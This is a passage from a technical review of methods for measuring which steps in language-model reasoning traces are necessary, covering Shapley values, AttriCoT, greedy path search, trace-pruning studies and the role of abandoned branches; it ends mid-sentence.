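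Mueller also recommends inserting a possible cause where it is absent, as well as removing it where it is present. The success rate with one branch alone corresponds to the insertion test. Steering the model into B would show that B can solve the problem, which removing B does not show.

### Removing branches together

Removing branches together is the most direct way to find redundant ones, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each added branch. A trace of 144 sentences, the average in *Thought Anchors*, has 2^144 combinations, or about 2 × 10^43. Even testing every pair of sentences would take 10,296 removals. At 100 rollouts per removal, that is more than a million rollouts, compared with 14,400 for single sentences.

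Pairs wouldn't always be enough, either, since a puzzle such as 2, 3 and 4 has three first moves that can succeed.

Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. The experimenter could remove the branch with the largest effect, then test the others with that branch still removed. This works in the invented example because removing A reveals the importance of B. If two branches are fully redundant, however, removing either one alone has no effect, so the search has no obvious place to start.

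A reconstructed tree can help with this. If two nodes contain the same result, such as an area of 84, the experimenter can remove both together. They can also remove whole branches instead of individual sentences. Five main branches give only 32 combinations, which would take 3,200 rollouts at 100 per combination. The results would depend on how well the tree divides the trace, and they wouldn't show which sentence within a branch mattered.

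### Estimating Shapley values

Shapley values need the same combinations as joint removal. Xin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SalaMAnder*, give the formula for the value of component i among n components as

φ(i) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, s is the number of components in S, and v(S) is the model's score when only those components are present. For three branches, this gives the same result as averaging over the six orders.

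An experimenter can estimate the average from a random sample of orders. Li, Zhao and Huai (2026), in *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, do this to find which training examples, and which steps within them, are responsible for reliable answers. With M random orders of n components, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ, no true value is lower than its estimate by more than

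2√(ln(2n/δ) / 2M).

For 144 sentences, 1,000 orders and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.13, which would be larger than the effect of most sentences. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 173,000 orders and 25 million evaluations. The formula covers the worst case, so a real experiment might need far fewer evaluations, but it would still need many more than removing sentences one at a time.

SalaMAnder reduces the number of evaluations by sampling separately for each size of set. For each component, it draws at most m sets of every size, compares the score with and without the component, and stores the results for reuse. The number of evaluations grows in proportion to 2mn² instead of 2^(n + 1). With 16 components and m = 10, it needs at most 5,120 evaluations, compared with 65,536 for testing every combination.

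The components in Xin and colleagues' experiments were mathematical expressions in worked examples in the prompt, not steps in the model's own reasoning. They tested three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. For each set of worked examples, they counted the expressions with positive average Shapley values and correlated this count with the model's accuracy. The average correlations were 0.51, 0.33 and 0.31 for the three models, while individual correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.82. Counting all the expressions gave averages of 0.14, −0.14 and −0.10, so the Shapley values added information, but not reliably.

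They also removed or altered the highest- and lowest-scoring expressions in several worked examples. Changing a low-scoring expression almost always did less harm than changing a high-scoring one. But removing either kind, or putting errors in it, often did little harm.

The published score multiplies the average log probability of the answer by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. Log probabilities are never positive, so this formula would rank a wrong answer above almost any correct one. The experiments presumably used a different measure of confidence, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

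Because a model's output varies randomly, researchers must also choose whether to sample each combination once or repeatedly. *llmSHAP*, a 2025 study of Shapley methods for language models, finds that storing a single response for each combination saves time and preserves the mathematical properties of the Shapley value, but makes the model look less random than it is. Repeated sampling gives a more stable estimate but takes more compute, especially for reasoning models, because every sample can include a long trace.

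### Does a Shapley value show that a branch was necessary?

Shapley values avoid missing redundant causes, at least in simple cases. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces a model's output back to passages in a long prompt, proves this for two situations. Each passage gets a positive value if any one of several is enough to produce the output, because adding it before the others produces the output, and also if all of them are required, because adding it after the others does.

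However, a branch's Shapley value can't show whether the branch was necessary. If either of two branches is enough for success, each has a value of 0.5. Each also has a value of 0.5 if success requires both. But removing one branch makes no difference in the first case and causes failure in the second.

The average also includes combinations that would never occur in practice. Two of the large contributions in B's table come from comparing B with a model that has no approach available. We set that model's success rate to zero, but if it guessed correctly 20 percent of the time, B's value would fall from 0.364 to 0.297. When the method is applied to sentences, many combinations would leave disconnected fragments that the model wouldn't plausibly have written. How it reacts to them may not tell us much about how it uses a normal trace.

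Defenders can reply that the Shapley value is the only way to share credit that has four reasonable properties, which Xin and colleagues list as linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency. Linearity means that if a score combines several others, each component's credit combines in the same way. The dummy property gives no credit to a component that never makes a difference. Symmetry gives equal credit to interchangeable components, and efficiency makes the credit add up to the total. Xin and colleagues also say that the definition doesn't require the components to be independent. They acknowledge that strong dependence can cause problems, but expect little redundancy between mathematical expressions because each tends to have its own role.

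These are good reasons to use Shapley values to divide credit, but they don't answer the objection about necessity. The point about redundancy may hold for short worked examples, but it is much less convincing for long reasoning traces, where models often check and repeat their results. A high Shapley value is best treated as a reason to test a branch further, by removing it both alone and together with its likely substitutes.

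### AttriCoT: fitting a causal model to one trace

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, take a cheaper approach called AttriCoT. It estimates how much each part of a finished trace depends on every earlier part, without generating any new text. It has three stages:

1. Divide the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer into units. In the experiments, Wei and colleagues split the reasoning at blank lines and merged neighboring steps when there were more than 100.
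2. Delete one unit at a time and run the model over the remaining text. For every later unit, record how probable the model finds the words it originally wrote.
3. Fit an equation that explains these probabilities by which earlier units were present.

The equation for unit t is

Sₜ = γₜ + Σ αₛ,ₜ I(xₛ) + Σ βᵣ,ₜ I(yᵣ) + uₜ,

where Sₜ is the average log probability of the unit's tokens. Each I is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it has been deleted, x stands for units of the prompt, and y for earlier units of the output. The numbers α and β measure how much each unit contributes, γₜ is a constant, and uₜ covers whatever the equation doesn't explain. Together, the equations form a structural causal model, meaning a set of equations that state how each part depends on the parts before it.

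A prompt and trace with 100 units need about 100 runs over existing text, one per unit, which takes far less compute than resampling. But as with other methods that delete a step and keep the rest, the later text may still contain that step's result.

In the default version of the causal model, the equation for each unit has as many unknowns as there are different measurements (one for the full text and one for each earlier unit deleted). The equation therefore fits the measurements exactly, and each score is just the drop in log probability when that single unit is missing. In the triangle trace with two derivations of 84, both derivations could score near zero for the final division.

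Wei and colleagues also tested a version with twice as many runs, where each extra run deleted a random pair of units. With 100 units there are 4,950 pairs, so 100 extra runs have only about a 2 percent chance of including any particular redundant pair. Even if a run does delete that pair, the equation only adds separate effects together, so it has no term for cases where either unit alone is enough. Wei and colleagues mention that other equations could include such combinations.

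They compared AttriCoT with the masking method of Bogdan and colleagues, which measures changes in the probabilities of all possible tokens instead of only the words the model wrote. For each unit, they deleted the earlier units that a method ranked highest, up to 20 percent of them, and measured how much less probable the unit became. The next table shows the area under the resulting curve (higher is better), with AttriCoT first and the masking method second. The first three models are versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

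| Dataset | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 231.0 / 195.6 | 216.7 / 181.8 | 138.6 / 123.4 | 166.6 / 161.3 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 265.5 / 234.9 | 256.1 / 221.3 | 98.4 / 84.2 | 147.6 / 134.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 253.5 / 223.2 | 264.4 / 228.2 | 131.9 / 118.8 | 139.6 / 127.6 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 166.8 / 149.2 | 203.0 / 176.0 | 65.2 / 54.3 | 84.9 / 70.3 |
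| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 277.1 / 273.7 | 347.6 / 335.3 | 174.2 / 173.7 | 291.7 / 292.4 |

AttriCoT did better in 19 of the 20 comparisons, though the differences on ZebraLogic were small. The version with twice as many runs improved the scores by at most about 1 percent.

The test somewhat favors AttriCoT because it measures the same quantity AttriCoT uses to rank units. It also can't reveal redundant units that every method ranks too low. If two derivations of 84 both score near zero, neither is in the top 20 percent, so the test never deletes them together. The results support AttriCoT for quickly finding steps with large individual effects, but they aren't good evidence that low-scoring steps did nothing.

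Wei and colleagues also asked language models to rank the earlier units by importance. On GSM8K, the best of these rankings scored 135.8 for DS-Llama-8B, 153.5 for DS-Qwen-14B, 62.1 for DS-Qwen3-8B and 72.1 for Qwen3-8B, all below AttriCoT and the masking method. The language models' judgments of which steps depend on which were thus poor predictors of what happens when steps are deleted. This is another reason to be cautious about reasoning trees whose edges come from a language model.

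The scores also show that a step's influence on later steps falls quickly over the first few steps and then levels off. Dependence on the prompt starts high, gradually decreases, and rises again in the middle or later part of the trace. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model may be returning to the question to check its answer, but they haven't tested this.

Average scores were generally lower for longer outputs. For DS-Llama-8B, the average was 0.21 on GSM8K and 0.03 on GPQA. Longer traces may repeat more of their results, which would make single deletions less effective. They also contain more pairs of unrelated steps, and this alone would lower the average.

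### Following the strongest link backwards

Some methods look for a single path through the trace instead of scoring every step. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) start from the answer and find the sentence whose removal most increases the answer's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the model finds a text. They then find the earlier sentence with the largest effect on that one, and continue back to the passage the model had to read. They call the result the key reasoning path.

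Nie and colleagues used it to study reasoning that the source passage doesn't support. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered questions about news articles, the article supported 67.4 percent of its answers, but it supported every sentence in only 6 percent of its reasoning traces. When they counted only the sentences on the key path, 39.1 percent of traces were fully supported. They conclude that unsupported statements are more common in the reasoning than in the answers, even when they exclude less relevant sentences. Part of the increase from 6 to 39.1 percent is expected, because a shorter path has fewer sentences that could be unsupported.

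This kind of search is greedy, meaning it takes the strongest link at each point and never revisits that choice. If a step depends on two earlier results, as the radius depends on the area and half the perimeter, the path includes only one of them. If two derivations lead to the area, removing either one may have almost no effect, so the search could follow an unrelated sentence instead. An unsupported statement on a route the search missed would not count against the trace.

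The search also assumes that local effects form a meaningful chain. In the trace with the wrong half-perimeter, the search could lead back from the correct answer to the check, and from the check to the mistake. This path would explain how the model came to write the answer, but it would include a mistake that wasn't necessary for reaching the answer.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) acknowledges a similar limitation in its method, which labels reasoning steps "decorative" if they have little effect on the answer. The paper describes the method as greedy and says it may miss some causal paths. Some of the steps it calls decorative could therefore be redundant steps that the model used.

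## How much of a reasoning trace can be removed without losing the answer?

Deleting a single step from a long trace rarely changes the answer, because the other steps usually contain enough information to replace it. Researchers therefore have to remove many steps to find out how much of a trace is dispensable. In the four studies that have done this, the share removed ranges from under 2 percent to nearly 90 percent, depending on the models, the problems and the definition of "necessary".

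### Replacing a step and regenerating the rest

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, shorten a trace by testing its steps in order. Their algorithm needs the correct answer to the problem and works as follows:

1. Check that the full trace gives the correct answer. If it doesn't, stop.
2. Have a model write a different step in place of the first one and continue to an answer. Repeat this k times.
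3. Make sure that the new text differs in meaning from the original step and what followed it.
4. Have a model score each altered trace. If the scores are low enough, keep the original step. Otherwise, drop it.
5. Repeat the test for each later step.

The result for each step is an estimate of what Pearl calls the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). This is the probability that the answer is correct with the original trace and wrong with the altered one:

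PNS ≈ 1 − (1/k) × Σ V(S̄ᵢ)

S̄ᵢ is the i-th altered trace and V is its score. If eight out of ten altered traces pass, the PNS is about 0.2, and the algorithm drops the step if the threshold is higher. V also measures coherence, so an altered trace that reaches the right answer by poor reasoning can count as a failure and make the original step look more necessary.

The formula is exact only if the original trace is certain to give the correct answer. Under that condition, Yu and colleagues don't need to assume monotonicity, which is doubtful for reasoning traces. But the algorithm checks the original trace only once, so the estimate may be too high.

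The paper defines the replacement as an incorrect step, but the prompts call only for a continuation or a step with a different meaning. The replacement can therefore be valid, such as Heron's formula in place of the height in the triangle problem, and the algorithm would then drop the original step. The algorithm tests whether the model can reach the answer another way from that point, which is close to testing whether the model needs the step. It doesn't test whether the rest of the original trace works without the step, because the model is never given that text.

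The next table gives the average number of steps and the accuracy before and after pruning. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct wrote all the replacements. For its own traces, the table gives results for the version in which it simply continued from the preceding steps.

| Model that wrote the trace | Problems | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | GSM8K | 8.1 → 2.0 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 9.2 → 5.1 | 82.6% → 87.4% |
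| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | AIME | 12.5 → 12.3 | 16.7% → 23.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GSM8K | 23.9 → 3.0 | 93.3% → 97.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH-500 | 50.3 → 11.0 | 87.6% → 94.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME | 108.7 → 76.7 | 43.3% → 56.7% |

On MATH-500, the algorithm removed 78 percent of QwQ's steps while accuracy rose by 6.7 percentage points. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the removed steps were redundant. But the published algorithm prunes only traces that already give the correct answer, so pruning alone can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. The extra correct answers must come from something else, perhaps the new attempts made along the way.

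### Whose alternative route?

The QwQ results come from the "external" version of the method, in which one model writes the trace and another writes the replacements. Yu and colleagues describe the second model as stronger. In this experiment it was Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, which is larger than QwQ but was less accurate on all three problem sets before pruning, as the table shows. The accuracy gap was wider in a parallel experiment, where DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the replacements. Before pruning, R1 scored 79.2 percent on AIME and V3 scored 25.0 percent.

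When a second model continues a reasoning trace after a step is replaced, the experiment measures what that model needs to finish the first model's work. A stronger model can recover from almost any replacement, which makes the original steps look unnecessary, while a weaker one may fail where the first model would have recovered, which makes them look essential.

Difficulty has a similar effect even with a single model. On AIME, the algorithm removed only 0.2 of the 12.5 steps in Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct's own traces. These traces may contain little waste, but the model solves only 16.7 percent of the problems, so it will also fail after most replacements, whichever step they replace. On GSM8K, it can often solve the problem from the question alone, so most steps will look unnecessary.

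The rollout instructions also matter because they tell the model to use only mathematical expressions and not to repeat earlier steps, so it isn't working as it normally would. In the direct and external versions, the prompt doesn't say which step to avoid. The algorithm requires the new text to differ in meaning from that step, but the paper doesn't explain how the algorithm enforces this. If the model wrote the same step again and the check missed it, the algorithm could drop a step that every successful rollout had used.

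### Deleting steps until the answer fails

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, keep the original text and look for a small part of it that still supports the answer. This part, which they call the core reasoning subsequence, has to meet two conditions.

The first is sufficiency. The model receives the problem, the remaining steps and the beginning of an answer, and completes the answer five times. Sufficiency is the share of completions that are correct.

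This condition alone would accept a core consisting of the sentence "The answer is 4". Nikankin and colleagues therefore also require attainability, a measure of how plausible the model finds the remaining text:

Attainability(T) = 1 − [PPL(T | x) − PPL(o | x)] / [PPL(a | x) − PPL(o | x)]

PPL is perplexity, x is the problem, T is the remaining text, o is the full trace and a is the correct answer given immediately. If the full trace has a perplexity of 2 and the immediate answer has a perplexity of 12, a shortened trace with a perplexity of 4 has an attainability of 1 − (4 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.8, the minimum for both conditions.

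The study tested five open models on MATH-500 and HARP, another set of competition problems. It kept only problems that the model solved with reasoning but got wrong without it in at least four out of five attempts. It then deleted every sentence that stated the answer or was enough on its own to produce it, and cut the trace at the earliest point where both conditions held. The remaining "sufficient prefix" averaged 34 to 64 percent of the trace, depending on the model and dataset.

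Of the 3,014 HARP traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B that met the earlier requirements, only 1,022 were still sufficient without the answer-stating sentences, and the rest were excluded. The remaining traces may be unusually redundant, because their other steps had to make up for the missing sentences.

The search for a core is greedy. It deletes one step and tests what remains. If both conditions still hold, the step stays out, and if not, it goes back in. The search ends when no single step can be removed. Nikankin and colleagues compared three orders of deletion:

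- **Activation-based:** Gradients inside the model estimate how strongly each step influences later ones. The search first discards steps with little direct or indirect influence on the end of the prefix, then tries to delete the rest, starting with the least influential.
- **Token-based:** Gemini-2.5-Pro reads the trace, picks out the steps that don't contribute, and ranks the others by importance.
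- **Random:** The search tries all the steps in random order.

The average core sizes, as percentages of the sufficient prefix, were:

| Model | HARP: activation | HARP: random | HARP: Gemini | MATH-500: activation | MATH-500: random | MATH-500: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
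| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

The activation-based order gave the smallest cores in nine of the ten comparisons, but it never beat a random order by more than four percentage points. In the tenth comparison, on OLMo-3's HARP traces, the random order did better. Gemini's ranking was worse than random in every comparison, so even a strong model's ranking is a poor guide to what can be deleted from a trace.

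The prefix is only part of the trace, so the cores make up an even smaller share of the full trace. Multiplying the averages suggests that they contain 7 to 19 percent of the original steps, or roughly 10 to 17 sentences.

### Is there only one core?

Nikankin and colleagues define the core as the shortest set of steps that meets both conditions. To be certain of finding it, one might have to test every subset of the prefix, which is impractical when the prefix has dozens of steps. The greedy search instead finds a set from which no single step can be removed. A trace may have many such sets, so the one found may not be the shortest.

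Suppose a trace about the triangle contains three results:

1. Half the perimeter is 21.
2. By Heron's formula, the area is 84.
3. From the height, the area is also 84.

Suppose also that the model needs half the perimeter and one statement of the area to give the radius. If the search deletes step 2 first, the core is steps 1 and 3; if it deletes step 3 first, the core is steps 1 and 2. Step 1 is in both cores, but each derivation of the area is essential in one and absent from the other.

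The random order provides some evidence that this happens in real traces. On OLMo-3's HARP traces, its cores were smaller on average than the activation-based ones, so for at least some traces it must have found a different, smaller set. Some of these differences could be noise, because each sufficiency test uses only five completions, but redundancy more naturally explains why such different orders work almost equally well.

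A step in a core is therefore necessary given the other steps in that core. It is necessary for the answer more generally only if it is in every core. An experimenter could partly test this by repeating the random search many times on one trace and recording how often each step survives. In the triangle example, step 1 would always survive, while steps 2 and 3 would each survive about half the time.

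Nikankin and colleagues analyze only the sufficient prefix partly to study a single path to the answer, since a full trace may contain several redundant sets of sufficient steps. Cutting the trace once the model has enough to answer removes any second solution that comes later, but it leaves earlier duplicates, such as a calculation that the model repeats before using it.

They also changed one step at a time by deleting it, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, or replacing its internal representation with an average from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, these changes had no meaningful effect on sufficiency. Yet joint deletion could remove most of the steps from the same traces before reaching a point where removing one more would spoil the answer.

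### Predicting which steps will stay in the core

Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, can be used to tell important steps from removable ones. They trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict a step's label from these activations. They labeled steps in the activation-based core as important and steps discarded in the first stage as removable. They excluded the steps in between, 40 to 53 percent of the average prefix, because they regard importance as a matter of degree.

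The probes were 80 to 84 percent accurate on balanced sets, where guessing would give 50 percent. When the model read each step without the preceding text, accuracy fell to 57 to 76 percent. Gemini reached no more than about 60 percent, even with the full trace. The activations come from the step and the text before it, so they contain information about the step's later importance before the model has written anything that uses it.

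Probes were about as accurate when the activations came from a different model processing the trace, with labels still taken from the model that generated the trace. The information is therefore probably not specific to the model that generated it.

These figures warrant caution. The labels depend on the model's gradients, so the probe may partly be learning which steps have large gradients. The researchers split individual steps between training and testing, so steps from one trace could be in both groups. They also reported the best test accuracy from any round of training, which tends to overstate accuracy on new data. Deleting steps in a random order would also have changed some of the labels. The probes show that activations help predict which steps this search will keep, but not necessarily which steps the answer requires.

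### Decorative steps and the True-Thinking Score

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* scores each step by changing its numbers slightly and forcing the model to answer immediately. The score is the change in the model's confidence in the answer it gave after the full trace, whether or not that answer was correct. This change measures necessity when the earlier steps are intact, and sufficiency when the numbers in all the earlier steps are altered too.

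The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is the average size of the two changes:

TTS = ½ × (|change with intact context| + |change with altered context|)

The second setting helps detect redundancy. Suppose a trace derives the triangle's area from Heron's formula and then again from the height. If the first derivation is intact, altering the second might lower the model's confidence only from 0.95 to 0.93. If the first is wrong, altering the second might lower it from 0.60 to 0.10. The TTS is then ½ × (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26, although the necessity part alone would suggest that the second derivation did almost nothing.

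Steps with a score close to zero are called "decorative". With a cutoff of 0.005, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on MATH were decorative, compared with about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. On AIME, only 6.4 percent of the steps from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored above 0.3, and only 2.3 percent scored above 0.7.

Because the score relies on forced answers, a useful early plan can look decorative. This could partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. The formula also leaves out the direction of each change, so a step that misleads the model can score high, and a "true-thinking" step isn't necessarily helpful.

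Removing steps together, in order of their scores, gives more direct and stronger evidence than the individual scores, which can miss redundant steps. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH after losing the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but accuracy fell quickly when the experimenters removed the highest-scoring steps first. The low-scoring steps were therefore ones the model could lose together when answering from the finished text.

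### Cutting everything after the first correct answer

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *STOP*, use a simpler rule, which keeps the trace up to the point where the correct answer first appears and deletes the rest. They don't test whether any earlier step is needed, so an abandoned branch stays in the trace if it comes before the answer.

Xu and colleagues shortened reasoning traces to create training data. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, each wrote up to four traces per question for 1,000 questions. The researchers kept correct traces of intermediate length and split them into nodes at sentence boundaries and words such as "However". Gemini-2.5-Flash labeled each node's function and arranged the nodes in a tree. The researchers then cut each trace off at the first correct answer and trained each model on its own shortened traces.

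The trained models wrote between 19.4 and 42.4 percent fewer tokens on three sets of problems:

| Model | Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 90.1% | 91.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 87.8% | 86.8% | 42.4% |
| Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 46.7% | 28.9% |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 84.0% | 83.2% | 40.1% |
| Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 87.9% | 87.7% | 36.5% |
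| Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 40.0% | 19.4% |

The paper gives conflicting accuracies in a few places. The figures here come from its main table. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the Qwen model's gain of ten percentage points there amounts to three problems.

Pruning accounts for only part of the saving. On MATH-500, the Qwen model averaged 3,678 tokens before training, 2,989 after training on its own full traces, and 2,118 after training on the shortened ones. The position of the cut also affected accuracy, which fell to 81.8 percent after training on traces cut at random points, although the average length was similar at 1,992 tokens.

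Xu and colleagues also compared reasoning trees for medium-difficulty MATH-500 problems, using new traces that the Qwen model wrote before and after training. The comparison therefore doesn't show the same tree with branches removed. The average tree shrank from 15.2 to 11.1 nodes. Its maximum width fell from 5.2 to 3.5, while its maximum depth fell only from 6.3 to 5.6. The average distance between the first final answer and the end of the trace fell from 12.1 to 5.8 nodes, as expected from the pruning rule.

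The share of nodes devoted to exploration rose from 23.1 to 32.6 percent, but the number of exploration nodes barely changed if we can multiply the average shares by the average node counts. That gives 3.5 nodes before (23.1 percent of 15.2) and 3.6 after (32.6 percent of 11.1). Xu and colleagues describe the change as a shift of effort toward exploration, but the share rose because there was less of almost everything else, especially checking, which fell from about 4.7 nodes to 2.7.

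### Why the percentages aren't comparable

The four studies give quite different meanings to a necessary step:

| Study | A step counts as necessary if | What the percentage covers | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | The rollout model usually fails after writing something else | All steps (QwQ traces on MATH-500) | 22% |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Deleting it from what remains makes the text insufficient or implausible | Steps in the sufficient prefix | 18–31% |
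| *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* | Changing its numbers shifts the model's confidence | All steps (MATH) | About 40–70% score above 0.005 |
| Xu and colleagues | It comes no later than the first correct answer | Tokens in new traces after training | 58–81% |

The studies even define "step" differently. Yu and colleagues split traces at blank lines, so one of their steps can contain several sentences that Nikankin and colleagues would test separately.

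Different methods can keep very different amounts of the same trace without contradicting each other. Suppose a trace has 100 sentences, first states the correct answer in sentence 60, and then checks it. Xu and colleagues' rule would keep 60 sentences. Nikankin and colleagues might find that the first 50 are enough and reduce these to a core of 12, which they would report as 24 percent of the 50. Yu and colleagues' method could keep almost nothing if the problem is easy for the rollout model, or nearly everything if it is hard.

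### A removable step may have led to the later ones

The suggestion to convert to decimal can be removed from the finished bit-counting trace, but without it the model would have been less likely to write the conversion.

The search for a core can't detect this kind of help, because the model is given the surviving steps and doesn't have to write them. The attainability requirement is meant to exclude text that the model would be unlikely to write, but attainability is averaged over the whole text, so it can easily miss one unlikely idea. Suppose the remaining text has 300 tokens and a perplexity of 2, and deleting a hint reduces the probability of one crucial token from one in two to one in 1,000. The perplexity rises only to about 2.04, and attainability, on the scale in the earlier example, falls from 1 to 0.996. The search would accept the deletion even though the model would now almost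 never write the next step on its own.

Regenerating the text that follows a deletion would reveal this loss. Yu and colleagues do this, so their test is better suited to finding steps that make later ones possible. It still removes a hint if the model can succeed another way.

Training on pruned traces offers another kind of evidence, since the trained model has to produce its own solution. The True-Thinking Score study trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 traces without their lowest-scoring steps. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88 percent while the average length fell from 732 to 488 tokens. (The paper reports a reduction of 66 percent, but these figures give a reduction of one-third.)

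Yu and colleagues trained three small models on 1,229 pruned traces and, separately, on the full versions of the same traces. On MATH-500, Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 86.7 percent with the pruned traces and 59.8 percent with the full ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did better with the full traces, scoring 81.6 percent compared with 78.2 percent. Pruned traces seem to keep what these models need to learn, but pruning can still lower accuracy.

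Text that comes after a correct answer may still be useful. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy, averaged over both models and all three problem sets, was 76.1 percent after training on full traces and 72.6 percent after training on shortened ones. Much of the difference comes from AIME 2024, where the Llama model solved 18 problems after training on full traces and 12 after training on shortened ones. This is weak evidence because there are so few problems, but it is a reason not to assume that later checking is useless.

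Training also changes the model. If the trained model succeeds with shorter traces, it may have learned to do internally what it used to write down, or to choose a good method without the hint it once needed. Its success shows that a model can learn to do without the removed text, but the original model may still have depended on that text to find its solution.

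## Do abandoned branches help, harm or make no difference?

If a problem asks for one solution, the model's dead ends don't affect whether that solution is correct. For example, if the task is to make 24 from 3, 11, 11 and 12, then 12 × (3 − 11 / 11) is correct even if the model tried 11 + 11 first. The failed attempt may still have helped or hindered the model in finding the solution, but only experiments can show that.

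Other answers do depend on failed branches. To show that a solution is the only one, or that no solution exists, the model has to rule out the alternatives, so the branches it refutes are part of the proof.

### When a refuted branch is part of the proof

Suppose a coin is in one of three boxes, and exactly one of their labels is true:

- Box A: "The coin is in this box."
- Box B: "The coin is not in this box."
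- Box C: "The coin is not in box A."

A model might reason as follows:

1. If the coin is in A, the labels on A and B are both true, so it can't be there.
2. If it is in B, only the label on C is true, so it could be there.
3. If it is in C, the labels on B and C are both true, so it can't be there.
4. The coin is in B.

Deleting step 3 leaves text that no longer supports the answer. If the label on C instead read "The coin is not in this box," steps 1 and 2 would still be correct word for word, but the coin could be in either B or C. So those two steps alone can't establish that the coin is in B.

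The proof works without step 2, the successful case. The coin must be in one of the boxes, so ruling out A and C is enough.

After the deletion, a model might still answer B because B is the only box the remaining text describes as possible, or because the model checked C again without writing it down. An experimenter who scored only the final answer would wrongly conclude that step 3 was unnecessary to the proof. The puzzle with the changed label is a better test, because a model that answers B there has skipped a case.

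When a Game of 24 puzzle has no solution, as with 1, 1, 2 and 3, the proof that it has none consists entirely of dead ends. Kim and colleagues gave 100 unsolvable puzzles to a model they had trained on complete search trees, including the dead ends. The model ended its search without claiming a solution in 97 of them. Models trained in other ways nearly always gave an invalid answer.

The tree-trained model also solved all the solvable test puzzles, so it wasn't just ending every search without a solution. But in the general setup, the search kept only the first five moves the model generated at each state, whereas four numbers allow 24 first moves. If that limit applied here, the search couldn't have ruled out every branch, so ending it didn't prove that a puzzle had no solution.

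A refutation also has two parts, the working and the conclusion. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) proposes a format that marks them separately, so that a program can remove the working and keep the conclusion. In the coin puzzle, keeping only "the coin isn't in C" would let the model finish its argument, although a reader could no longer check that step from the trace.

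### Traces with fewer failed steps are more often correct

The main evidence that abandoned branches do harm comes from Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* They collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, using 300 competition problems from HARP and the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew a graph of each trace and colored every node as either a successful step or a failed attempt. The failed-step fraction (FSF) is

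FSF = number of failed nodes / number of all nodes.

"Failed" means that the model abandoned the attempt, not that the step was wrong, so a trace with an FSF of zero can still end with a wrong answer. A good proof can also have a high FSF. The graph of the coin puzzle would have five nodes for the question, the three cases and the answer. If Claude colored the two refuted cases as failed, the FSF would be 0.4, even though the proof needs both.

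Hard questions tend to produce both more failed attempts and more wrong answers, so Feng and colleagues only compared traces for the same question. Traces with a lower failed-step fraction (FSF) were more accurate for all ten models on both sets of questions. Shorter traces and traces with less checking were also more accurate for most models, but less consistently. How early the first failure came made little or no difference.

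They then used the FSF to choose between answers. For each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and each GPQA-Diamond question, they sampled 64 traces per model and took the answer from the trace with the lowest FSF. This was more accurate than choosing at random for every model on both sets, by about 5 to 13 percentage points on AIME. The method is useful because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

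Feng and colleagues call this causal evidence, but choosing between traces doesn't change any of them. A good early idea could lead to both a correct answer and few failed attempts. Choosing traces with a low FSF would then favor correct answers even if the failed attempts did no harm.

### What happens when a failed branch is deleted?

Their second experiment does change the traces. It used 80 incorrect HARP traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Claude identified where each failed branch began and ended. The researchers then cut the trace in three ways and had the model continue from each:

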